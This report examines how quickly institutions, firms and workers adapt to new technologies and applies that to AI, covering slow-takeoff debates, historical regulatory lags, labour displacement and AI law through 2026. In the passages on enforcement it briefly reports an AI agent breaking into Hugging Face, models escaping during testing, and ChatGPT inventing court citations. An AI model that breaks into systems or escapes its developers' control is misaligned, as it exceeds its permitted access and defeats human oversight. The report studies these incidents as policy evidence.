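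In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compared the pandemic with gradual AI progress. A slow takeoff is supposed to let people learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. She argued that the pandemic had offered all three opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them. Governments had learned from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but failed to apply the lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March, people were still dismissing the disease as "just like the flu". Krakovna concluded that, unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

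Critics replied that the comparison was unfair. One pointed out that most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for a virus but could be quick enough for AI if warnings come years before the worst danger. The same critic argued that the causes of AI misbehaviour would probably change little as systems grew stronger, whereas the pandemic brought new problems, such as a worldwide shortage of masks. Another reader answered that many of the failures in the pandemic involved well-understood problems, such as obstacles to expanding testing, and the critic accepted that this weakened the second argument.

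Another critic thought that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly, while AI would be doing a lot of visible work before it became dangerous. Krakovna partly agreed. She thought the response in 2020 was the better guide to a takeoff lasting months, while the poor preparation before 2020 was the better guide to a slow one. But she doubted that useful AI would alarm people, because someone with a robot at home might feel reassured that it had never tried to take over the world.

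The critics' strongest argument is about speed. In two months, an infection that doubles every three days goes through about 20 doublings, while AI's time horizon goes through only half a doubling if it doubles every four months. But in 2020 health ministries already existed, many had emergency powers, and everyone could see the hospitals filling up. Two months may be close to the fastest that governments can make a large decision, and a response to AI would often start with a dispute over which ministry is responsible.

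Responses to later Covid waves give some reason for hope. According to a review of Krakovna's essay, added after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. But the review also noted that Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant so as not to "cancel Christmas", and that some countries banned travel after Omicron was already spreading inside their borders. Institutions seem to get better at reacting to a threat they have recently faced, which would help with a series of similar AI incidents but much less with a new kind of incident.

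### What made some responses faster

The explosion of the steamboat Moselle, Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide each led to legislation within months or a couple of years. Whether the laws worked seems to have depended on how well prepared Congress was. In 1838 it hurriedly wrote a weak boiler law and had no agency to carry it out. A century later it had a drug bill that officials had been promoting for five years, and an agency whose inspectors had just tracked down the poisonous elixir. Scientists addressed the risks of recombinant DNA before any disaster, but they too could rely on an existing agency, which controlled their funding.

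Having few companies to regulate also helps, though less than one might expect. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and governments could negotiate with them. But by the 1950s three companies made nearly all American cars, and they resisted safety rules for years. A concentrated industry is easier to control but also better at lobbying. CFCs were easier to regulate because their makers had something else to sell, while nobody had a substitute for the car. Spray cans could use other gases or a simple pump, and chemical companies were developing new coolants.

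Insurers can improve safety where they pay for the damage and can inspect what they insure. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to examine factory boilers, which gave owners a reason to maintain them without any new law. Car insurers paid for crashes, but for decades they could mostly pass the cost on through premiums. So insurers' financial stake seems to improve safety mainly when they can tell safe customers from dangerous ones.

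Some regulated businesses wanted rules. Airlines did, and steamboat owners pushed for engineers to be licensed, perhaps because licensing saved them some of the cost of training and selecting staff. There are only seven cases, and several of these advantages often occurred together, so nobody can work out how much each one contributed. The ozone response, for example, had a frightening discovery, a concentrated industry and available substitutes.

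*Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests that regulation of AI would be slow. It lists artificial intelligence among technologies that are too varied and vaguely defined to regulate easily, because a single name covers many activities with different risks. Regulators could write a pressure test into a rule about boilers, but for a rule about "AI" they first have to define which systems it covers.

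### How the choice of cases and dates changes the lag

The lags in the table depend on which event we count from. The 1938 law on medicines came about 90 years after the first complaints about adulterated drugs, five years after the 1933 bill, and nine months after the 1937 deaths. For cars, the lag is 67 years from an early pedestrian death or one year from Nader's book. CFCs had been on sale for more than four decades before anyone suspected them, so counting from their first wide use would mean blaming governments for not responding to a problem nobody knew about.

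A writer can make governments look hopelessly slow by measuring the lag from the first victim, or defend them by measuring it from the scandal just before the law. It would be fairer to set the rule for the starting date before looking up the dates, and to report separate lags from first use, first evidence of a problem and first wide agreement that there was one.

The table is also biased because it includes only cases that ended with a response someone thinks worked. Suppose ten technologies begin to cause harm in the same year. Five get an effective law after ten years, and the other five still have none after 50. A historian who studies only the successes will report an average lag of ten years, when the true average is at least 30.

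Historians can also make lags look longer than they were. They write about disasters and landmark laws, and seldom about dangers that engineers or courts dealt with quietly. A list of slow laws also leaves out the premature ones. Britain's red flag law, which required someone to walk in front of self-propelled vehicles, came about 30 years before the country had many cars.

The most serious bias concerns the size of the harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that environmental regulation usually trails behind new technologies and then catches up, which counts as success only if the environment can withstand the damage done in the meantime. Congress could take 36 years to control steamboat boilers because even the worst explosion left nearly everyone alive and able to debate further laws.

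## How fast did firms and workers adjust to earlier technologies?

Much of the adjustment to a new technology needs no legislation. Companies reorganise their work around it, and people whose jobs disappear look for others. Economists who followed both processes over decades found that companies usually took a long time to reorganise, and that many of the workers who lost their jobs never fully recovered.

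### How long technologies took to arrive

Economists call the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country its adoption lag. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that this lag averaged 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The technologies ranged from steamships and the telegraph to MRI scanners and the internet.

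The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country varied widely. An earlier version of the study, Comin and Hobijn (2008), put the average lag at 47 years and the median at 35. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. This trend was about as steep before 1950 as after it, so it began long before computers.

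Comin and Hobijn inferred most of these dates from the shape of each country's growth curve. Use of a technology tends to rise steeply just after it arrives and then more slowly, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started late. For steam and motor ships, they estimated arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method produced usable dates for only about two thirds of the cases with enough data.

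Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. Their average lag is 41 years, and these are some of the figures behind it:

| Technology | Year the count starts | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
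| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The table probably exaggerates how much faster technologies now spread. It counts solar power's lag from a silicon cell at Bell Labs, decades before most people could have bought one, but counts 4G's from its commercial launch in Norway, after engineers had solved the hardest problems. Recent technologies also haven't existed long enough to have long lags. The 4G data end in 2023, so the longest possible lag in them is 14 years. Still, lags also shortened considerably among nineteenth-century inventions, which have had plenty of time to spread everywhere.

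A technology can also arrive without many people using it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. For cars, the figure is about 24%. Their 4G figures include everyone who lives within reach of a network, even people who have no phone.

### Why fast adoption can make adaptation harder

An adoption lag is how long people wait for a technology, and a response lag is how long they wait for effective safeguards. A short adoption lag may leave a country worse protected. Suppose it takes 30 years after a machine is invented for anyone to learn how to make it safe. If the machine reaches a country after 50 years, the country can import the safeguards along with it. If it arrives after five years, the country will use it for 25 years before anyone knows how to make it safe. Late adopters in the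 nineteenth century lost a lot of income by waiting, but they could learn from other people's accidents. A company that puts an AI model online can make it available in most countries at once, which leaves few late adopters to learn from accidents elsewhere.

### Why electric motors took decades to pay off

In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American manufacturers replaced this system with electric motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930.

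The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of a technology whose benefits come late. At first, factory owners often added electric motors to the equipment they already had. In this arrangement, called group drive, each motor turned a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. Group drive saved some energy but changed little else about the factory.

The larger gains came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, factories did not need braced walls and could be light, single-storey buildings. Workers had often carried materials back and forth, but managers could now arrange the machines in the order the materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

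*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) shows that the benefits appeared late. For about three decades, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity therefore rose by at most about 35% over those three decades, compared with 76% in the 1920s alone. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause was probably something that most factories had in common.

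Factory owners had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, and replacing them seldom paid. The price of electricity from power companies did not fall substantially until after about 1914. In the 1920s, conditions favoured investment, and companies building new plants could design them around unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor. Much of the adjustment therefore came from new factories rather than improvements to old ones.

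Changes in the labour market also contributed to the productivity gains. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages rose, relative to prices, to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier. Employers became choosier in hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that the changes in technology and in the labour market reinforced each other. If they are right, the delay of several decades is not a clean estimate of how long factories need to adjust to electricity, because some of the gains depended on events largely unrelated to electricity.

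Even a company with plenty of money and few competitors can take just as long. Inventors had developed mechanical switches for connecting telephone calls by the 1880s, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, only began to replace its operators in the late 1910s. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) found that it took nearly a century to automate this single function. Operators had once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and nearly everything else the company did depended on how they worked, so AT&T couldn't simply replace them with machines.

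### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how part of the delay could be an error in the statistics.

1. A company buys a new technology and assigns staff to redesign its processes, write software and train their colleagues.
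2. National statisticians count the pay of these staff as a cost, but mostly don't count the new processes and skills as something the company has produced. Measured productivity therefore understates what the company has achieved.
3. Later the new processes help the company to produce more goods. Statisticians count the goods but not the earlier investment that made them possible, so they overstate productivity growth.
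4. Once investment settles down to a steady rate, the error disappears.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year, or $10 million in total. It assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning how the company works. Measured output drops to $9 million, and productivity appears to fall by 10%, although the redesign may be worth the missing $1 million. The next year all 100 return to their old jobs, and the better process raises their output by 5% to $10.5 million. Measured output per worker therefore rises by nearly 17%. If the redesign had been counted as $1 million of output, the measured rise would have been 5%, from $10 million to $10.5 million.

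Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate these invisible investments. If a company's market value rises by more than it has visibly invested, they attribute the difference to new processes, skills and other assets that don't appear in its accounts. In the published version (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), they estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level after correcting for investments of this kind related to computers and software. In 2018 they found that the effects of AI were small but growing. The method relies on investors valuing companies correctly, and it could count overpriced shares or monopoly profits as investment in skills and processes.

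The J-curve makes productivity a poor early test of whether companies are adjusting. Productivity could be flat because companies are still working on a redesign that will raise it later, or because the technology is disappointing. The economist Robert Gordon takes the second view of recent technologies. To tell the two apart, one would have to look at the redesign itself, including how many hours staff spend on it and whether it has changed anybody's job. Even a successful redesign may not be adaptation, since a bank could raise productivity with AI by dropping the human checks that used to catch fraud.

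### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

Workers may wait even longer than companies for the benefits. The economic historian Robert Allen named the early decades of British industrialisation "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of industrial workers in the 1840s. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the pause as half a century in which industry innovated and accumulated capital while wages stagnated.

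Historians disagree about how flat wages were. To compare what workers could buy in 1790 and 1840, they have to estimate the prices of food, rent and clothing from patchy records. Gregory Clark's estimates show purchasing power growing sooner and faster than in the figures Allen relies on. Averages also combine people with very different experiences, such as handloom weavers, whom machines replaced, and the mechanics who maintained those machines.

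Half a century is longer than most working lives. If Allen is right, someone who entered a mill as a child early in the pause, when Parliament's limits on working hours went largely unenforced, could have grown old before wages improved much. That worker's grandchildren did benefit from the technology.

### What happened to the telephone operators

Researchers can follow individual American telephone operators to see what happened to them after machines replaced them, which isn't possible for displaced workers in the Industrial Revolution using national wage figures.

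In 1920, operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women, and AT&T was the country's largest employer. Over the next 20 years, telephone companies installed mechanical switching in more than half of the American network, so that customers could dial numbers themselves. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial telephones in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

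"Answering the Call of Automation" covers 2,846 U.S. cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had mechanized local telephone switching by 1940. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. This removed nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group telephone companies mostly recruited. Because operators usually stayed only a short time, mechanization may have closed off a first job for as much as 10% to 15% of the women in some age groups.

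The next cohorts of young women were no less likely to have jobs than earlier cohorts. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about as well, and some worked in restaurants, which paid less. Much of the new secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of significantly lower wages in these cities, although the wage data for the period are limited.

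The women who already worked as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross found them again ten years later by linking census records to family trees posted on a genealogy website, because many had married and changed their names. They compared operators in cities that had switched with operators elsewhere, and with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

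Operators whose city switched were eight percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later. Those who had been over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to have any job. Operators who were still working were about ten percentage points more likely to have moved into a lower-paid occupation. The effects would probably have been larger if fewer women had left paid work anyway as they grew older.

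The success of the later cohorts may not carry over to AI. A mechanical switch could connect calls but couldn't type a letter or serve lunch, so it couldn't take over the jobs that replaced operating. AI, by contrast, can do parts of many office jobs. The economy also mattered, as job losses seem to have outweighed new jobs in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing or that the Great Depression had hit hard. But workers may have longer to plan for AI, because most occupations it threatens probably won't disappear from a city overnight the way local operator jobs often did.

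### The China shock

Economists have since followed displaced workers on a much larger scale. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports put many American factories out of business. The cause was trade, not technology, but a worker whose factory closes faces much the same problem either way.

Most economists had expected only modest harm, because they assumed that workers would move to other industries and regions. But as *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) points out, earlier research had already found that people who lost jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn permanently less than otherwise similar workers, whatever the reason for the layoff. Later work found that these losses were worse in recessions. Two workers with the same skills may therefore fare very differently if AI replaces one during a boom and the other during a slump.

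Autor and colleagues combined employment records with census data to follow American workers from 2000 to 2019, and compared areas whose industries faced more competition from China with areas that faced less. By 2019, the more exposed areas had lost many factory jobs but had gained an even larger number of jobs in other sectors. The new jobs were mostly in industries that pay relatively low wages, such as shops, restaurants, schools and local medical services.

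Most of the people who had worked in the factories did not take these jobs. On average, they became more likely to be out of work or in lower-paid work outside manufacturing, and less likely to move to another area. Workers who had no college education or had already been poorly paid had the most trouble. According to a January 2025 draft of *Places versus People*, the former factory workers generally stayed in the same area as they aged and did not make up their lost earnings. The recovery came almost entirely from young adults and from immigrants taking their first American jobs. The paper's abstract calls this adjustment "generational", since many of the new workers were still children when the imports arrived.

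An exposed area could therefore gain jobs while a smaller share of its adults worked. For example, a town might have 1,000 adults, 600 of them employed. Its factory closes, few of the workers leave, and young people and immigrants arrive to fill new jobs in shops and clinics. If the town ends up with 1,080 adults, 630 of them employed, employment has risen by 5% but the employment rate has fallen from 60% to about 58%.

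The conclusion about places also depended on the years studied. Studies using data up to 2007 found that other sectors had not replaced the lost factory jobs, but the exposed areas recovered after 2010. The conclusion about the original workers stayed much the same with 12 more years of data.

Germany and Switzerland lost fewer jobs than the United States because they sold much more to China, while some Japanese regions gained jobs by importing Chinese components. Cheaper imports also benefited consumers. The research on exposed areas compares them with other areas, so it doesn't show whether Americans as a whole were better or worse off.

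### Which labour indicators would reveal this?

In the American cases, much of the adjustment came from new plants and new workers. Many of the people first affected never caught up, but an official who looked only at total employment 10 or 20 years later could have concluded that everyone had adjusted.

Harm to workers in one occupation can be hard to see in national totals, even when someone checks them carefully. Suppose an occupation employs 2% of a country's workers, and automation leaves 7% of those workers permanently without jobs. National employment then falls by 0.14%, far too little to notice among the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

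For a better indicator, a statistics office could list everyone who held a job exposed to AI in 2026, match them with similar workers in less exposed jobs, and compare the two groups' earnings every year. The office would have to keep people on the list after they left the occupation, the region or the workforce. A survey of working translators, for example, would miss everyone who had given up translating, and average pay might rise only because the lowest-paid had left.

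The office should follow new entrants separately. Existing telephone operators suffered most in the decade after automation, but the youngest women lost the largest share of openings. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners and keeping their experienced staff, a list of people employed in 2026 won't show that school-leavers are struggling to find work.

Such records can also show whether a society is getting better at helping people adjust to these changes. If workers displaced in 2029 lose less income over two years than similar workers displaced in 2026, the harm from each lost job has fallen. The comparison should allow for age, occupation and the state of the economy, since a boom in 2029 would make even an ineffective retraining programme look effective.

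Waiting for a new generation of workers would be a slow way to adjust to AI. Raising and educating a worker takes about as long as the towns in the China study took to recover, and faster AI progress wouldn't shorten that time. The new jobs might not last either. Young women who became typists instead of operators could expect to find typing work for decades, but before today's students graduate, AI may be able to do the work they are training for.

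Ten-year follow-ups would also come too late to guide policy on AI, but a quick survey can give an earlier warning. In a 1933 report that Feigenbaum and Gross cite, the US Women's Bureau reported on 78 displaced telephone operators after one year. The telephone company had rehired 18 of them, and 33 had found work in other industries, often after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay. The other 27 had neither returned to the company nor found work in another industry.

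## Are laws, regulators and courts keeping up with AI?

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By December 2026, much of the Act applied, three American states had passed laws on the most capable models, and several state attorneys general were suing OpenAI. Governments have clearly made decisions about AI, but there is much less evidence that those decisions have reduced any harm.

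### Why counting laws misleads

A simple count of AI laws gives trivial and important ones equal weight. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) takes examples from AGORA, a dataset of AI laws and policies. One section of a flood-forecasting act covers hydrology fellowships and mentions AI as a possible research topic. Another act sets up AI training for federal purchasing staff. Either could add as much to the count as the whole AI Act. A law that loosens the rules also adds to the count.

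Other legal indicators measure later stages of the response, and each has its own blind spot.

| Indicator | Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | Noticing | Legislators think a problem matters | Whether any bill will pass |
| Laws passed | Deciding | A government has committed itself | Whether anyone has to do anything yet |
| Duties in force | Carrying out | Companies have obligations | Whether companies meet them |
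| Staff and budgets | Carrying out | Someone could check | Whether they check, or check well |
| Enforcement actions | Carrying out | Someone is checking | Whether few actions mean obedience or neglect |
| Cases decided | Carrying out | How a law applies in practice | What happens in disputes that settle or never reach court |
| Harm per use | Harm falling | Whether people are safer | Which response made them safer |

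The early indicators also tend to improve first for political reasons. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) describes how this happened in North Carolina, where the executive branch could set up inventories of AI systems and oversight teams on its own authority, but public enforcement and a right for individuals to sue needed the legislature. House Bill 934 had passed two committees by 6 May 2025 and gone to a third, where it remained when the study came out 18 months later. Voters can see an inventory immediately, while a right to sue is mostly valuable after someone has been hurt.

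### The EU AI Act from proposal to duties

The Commission's proposal regulated AI by use, with strict rules for software that screened job applicants but not for spam filters. This left a gap for general-purpose models, which one company trains and thousands of others build into their products. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, was among those who pointed out the gap in a consultation in August 2021. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), by the institute's head of European policy, argues that ChatGPT only made the problem politically impossible to ignore.

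Legislators rewrote the EU's AI Act as they negotiated it. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, suggested that general-purpose models might need separate treatment. The Council agreed on some duties for their providers in December 2022. Parliament added tiered rules on 14 June 2023, and the two reached a deal that December, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). Providers of general-purpose models now have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data, though the duties are lighter for most open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also test and secure them and report serious incidents.

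The length of the lag depends on which date is treated as its end. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) counts about 610 days from ChatGPT's launch to 1 August 2024, when the EU AI Act entered into force. The duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, and the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Measured to that last date, the lag is 44 months from ChatGPT's launch, or five years from the consultation. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

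The same paper simulates two ways to shorten such a delay. Passing the Act a year earlier cuts its measure of total social burden by 64%, while halving the two-year rollout cuts it by 30%. The two are about equally effective per month gained, because earlier passage brings the midpoint of the response forward by a year and the faster rollout brings it forward by six months.

Uuk helped shape the rules he defends, so he has some reason to think well of them, but the dates support him. If the EU had passed the 2021 proposal within a year, the law would have had no rules for the models behind ChatGPT. Legislators also left much of the detail to a code of practice, which the Commission can update without reopening the Act.

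The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, education and migration. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the EU published the final text on 24 July 2026, nine days before the deadline. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

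The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the 16-month postponement of AI rules, including those for recruitment software, to late technical standards and late preparation by national governments. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that member states had to name a national contact point by 2 August 2025, but the Commission's list had eight of the 27 by March 2026. Postponing may have been sensible, since companies would otherwise have paid to comply without knowing what counted as complying. But the rules for recruitment software will now start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 16-fold during the postponement.

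The July regulation also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support this. An indicator that recorded the original duty in 2025 would now be out of date if nobody had updated it.

### The first months of enforcement

In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident. The Commission's new powers, which legislators had spent years creating, began days later. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that three weeks after that, on 24 August, the Commission's AI Office formally asked model providers for information for the first time.

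The EU AI Office is small for its task. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wants to add 38 more if the 2027 budget allows. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Nobody has established how many inspectors would be enough, but the 72 people in the two most relevant teams are well short of that recommendation.

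By late November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where in the EU they had effects, and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). An open letter urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, with measures ranging from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, which the EU has little capacity to verify.

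The incidents may also have exposed a gap in the Act. It governs models placed on the EU market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether it covers models that escape while a company is testing them. Legislators added general-purpose models to the Act before passing it, but covering these escapes may now require an amendment, unless the Commission or the courts can interpret the existing text broadly enough.

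### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A year is fast, but California took 23 months counting from its first attempt, SB 1047, which was introduced in February 2024. That bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

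Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that California legislators gave up safety and liability provisions to pass their law, after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's legislature had passed its bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed it only in December. Its duties start on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with a law in 2026, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

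Anthropic supported all three. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company had favoured transparency because nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew exactly what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to justify mandatory outside testing and a government power to block a model's release. So one of the RAISE Act's supporters considered its approach inadequate about six months before its duties were due to begin.

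Thresholds based on training compute can become outdated just as quickly. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while Anthropic's proposal would apply from 10²⁵. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that these thresholds may become less useful because developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

Congress has done much less. In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee for an agency to license the most capable AI systems, and Congress has not created one. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. After the Hugging Face incident, some members proposed requiring developers to be able to shut down their models in an emergency, though this is only evidence that those members noticed the problem.

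### A harm that legislators dealt with faster

Legislators moved faster on sexual deepfakes. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale. The EU was already working on the bill to postpone its high-risk rules, and negotiators added a ban on AI systems that make such images without consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026), roughly 11 months after the scandal.

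It covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as other systems if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. A company that makes a general image generator therefore has to prevent a known abuse, but can still develop the ability to make realistic pictures.

The United States had acted earlier. Senators introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, after pupils at several schools made fake nude images of their classmates. It became law in May 2025 and immediately made publishing such images a federal crime. Platforms had another year to set up a process for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request.

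| Measure | Bill proposed | Approved | Main duties start | Months from bill to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | 51 (63) |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | 2024 | December 2027 | 79 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
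| US Take It Down Act, platforms | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 | 23 |
| EU ban on sexual deepfake systems | November 2025 (the bill it joined) | July 2026 | December 2026 | 12 |

Deepfakes were easier to legislate against because the victims were identifiable and the harm was familiar, so legislators didn't have to agree on what AI might do in future. They could also define the forbidden images fairly precisely, and in Europe a suitable bill happened to be partway through the legislative process. Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) links the ban directly to the Grok scandal, so the ban looks much like the laws that followed boiler explosions and poisonous medicines.

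How quickly the law responded depends on when you start counting. An app that "undressed" photographs of women became notorious in 2019, more than seven years before the EU's ban applied. The ban is only days old, and finding out whether it works would require surveying likely victims, such as secondary-school pupils, before and after it began. Counting removed images would not show this, because a platform that looked harder would remove more even if the number being made had not changed.

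### What courts can do without new statutes

Prosecutors and judges can apply old laws to new conduct. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November, about four months after the incident, which is less time than California took to pass SB 53.

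California's complaint accuses OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about it. ABC 10 News San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint also calls the company a public nuisance, a centuries-old legal concept. Other states' lawsuits concern ChatGPT's ordinary users. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), Florida sued in June and eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users.

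These suits show that officials can act quickly, but a judgment may take years, and a settlement might leave the legal question open. Lawsuits also mostly come after harm has happened. They can still change companies' behaviour earlier if companies expect to lose, though outsiders would have trouble separating that effect from everything else a company does for safety.

Courts have had to deal with AI in their own work too. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. That June the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 under an existing rule about honest filings. The fine came less than seven months after ChatGPT's release, a much faster response than boilers or medicines received.

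The courts' response doesn't seem to have stopped AI-invented material from appearing in filings. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed around 120 cases involving such material in May 2025 and more than 500 in November. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines and embarrassment were evidently not enough. But recorded cases could rise even if each lawyer who uses AI has become more careful, because more lawyers may be using it or judges may be checking more carefully. Courts could find out whether lawyers are becoming more careful by checking the citations in a random sample of filings each year and asking which lawyers had used AI.

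Changing the formal rules takes longer. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence. If a party offered such evidence without an expert witness, the judge would have to test its reliability as if an expert had presented it. Even with no delays, the rule could not take effect before December 2027. The committee behind it also drafted a rule on deepfakes and held it in reserve, in case courts start to see many deepfakes. Drafting a rule early takes little work and shortens the lag if the problem arrives.

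Insurers can change their terms without new laws, although American regulators have to approve many policies. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked for permission to exclude some AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These companies have noticed a risk, but an exclusion only moves a loss from the insurer to the customer or the victim. Exclusions would reduce harm if customers then used AI more carefully, or if specialist insurers offered cover on condition that they could inspect a company's systems, as Hartford did with factory boilers.

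### The case for slow and general law

Some lawyers would prefer legislators to do less. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) argues that states are rushing into rules with little evidence behind them. Its example is a proposal in Utah and Washington to make AI companion apps remind users at set intervals, sometimes every hour, that they are using AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders help, and they could teach people to ignore important warnings. Many state laws also lack sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, and provide too little funding to collect data on whether they work.

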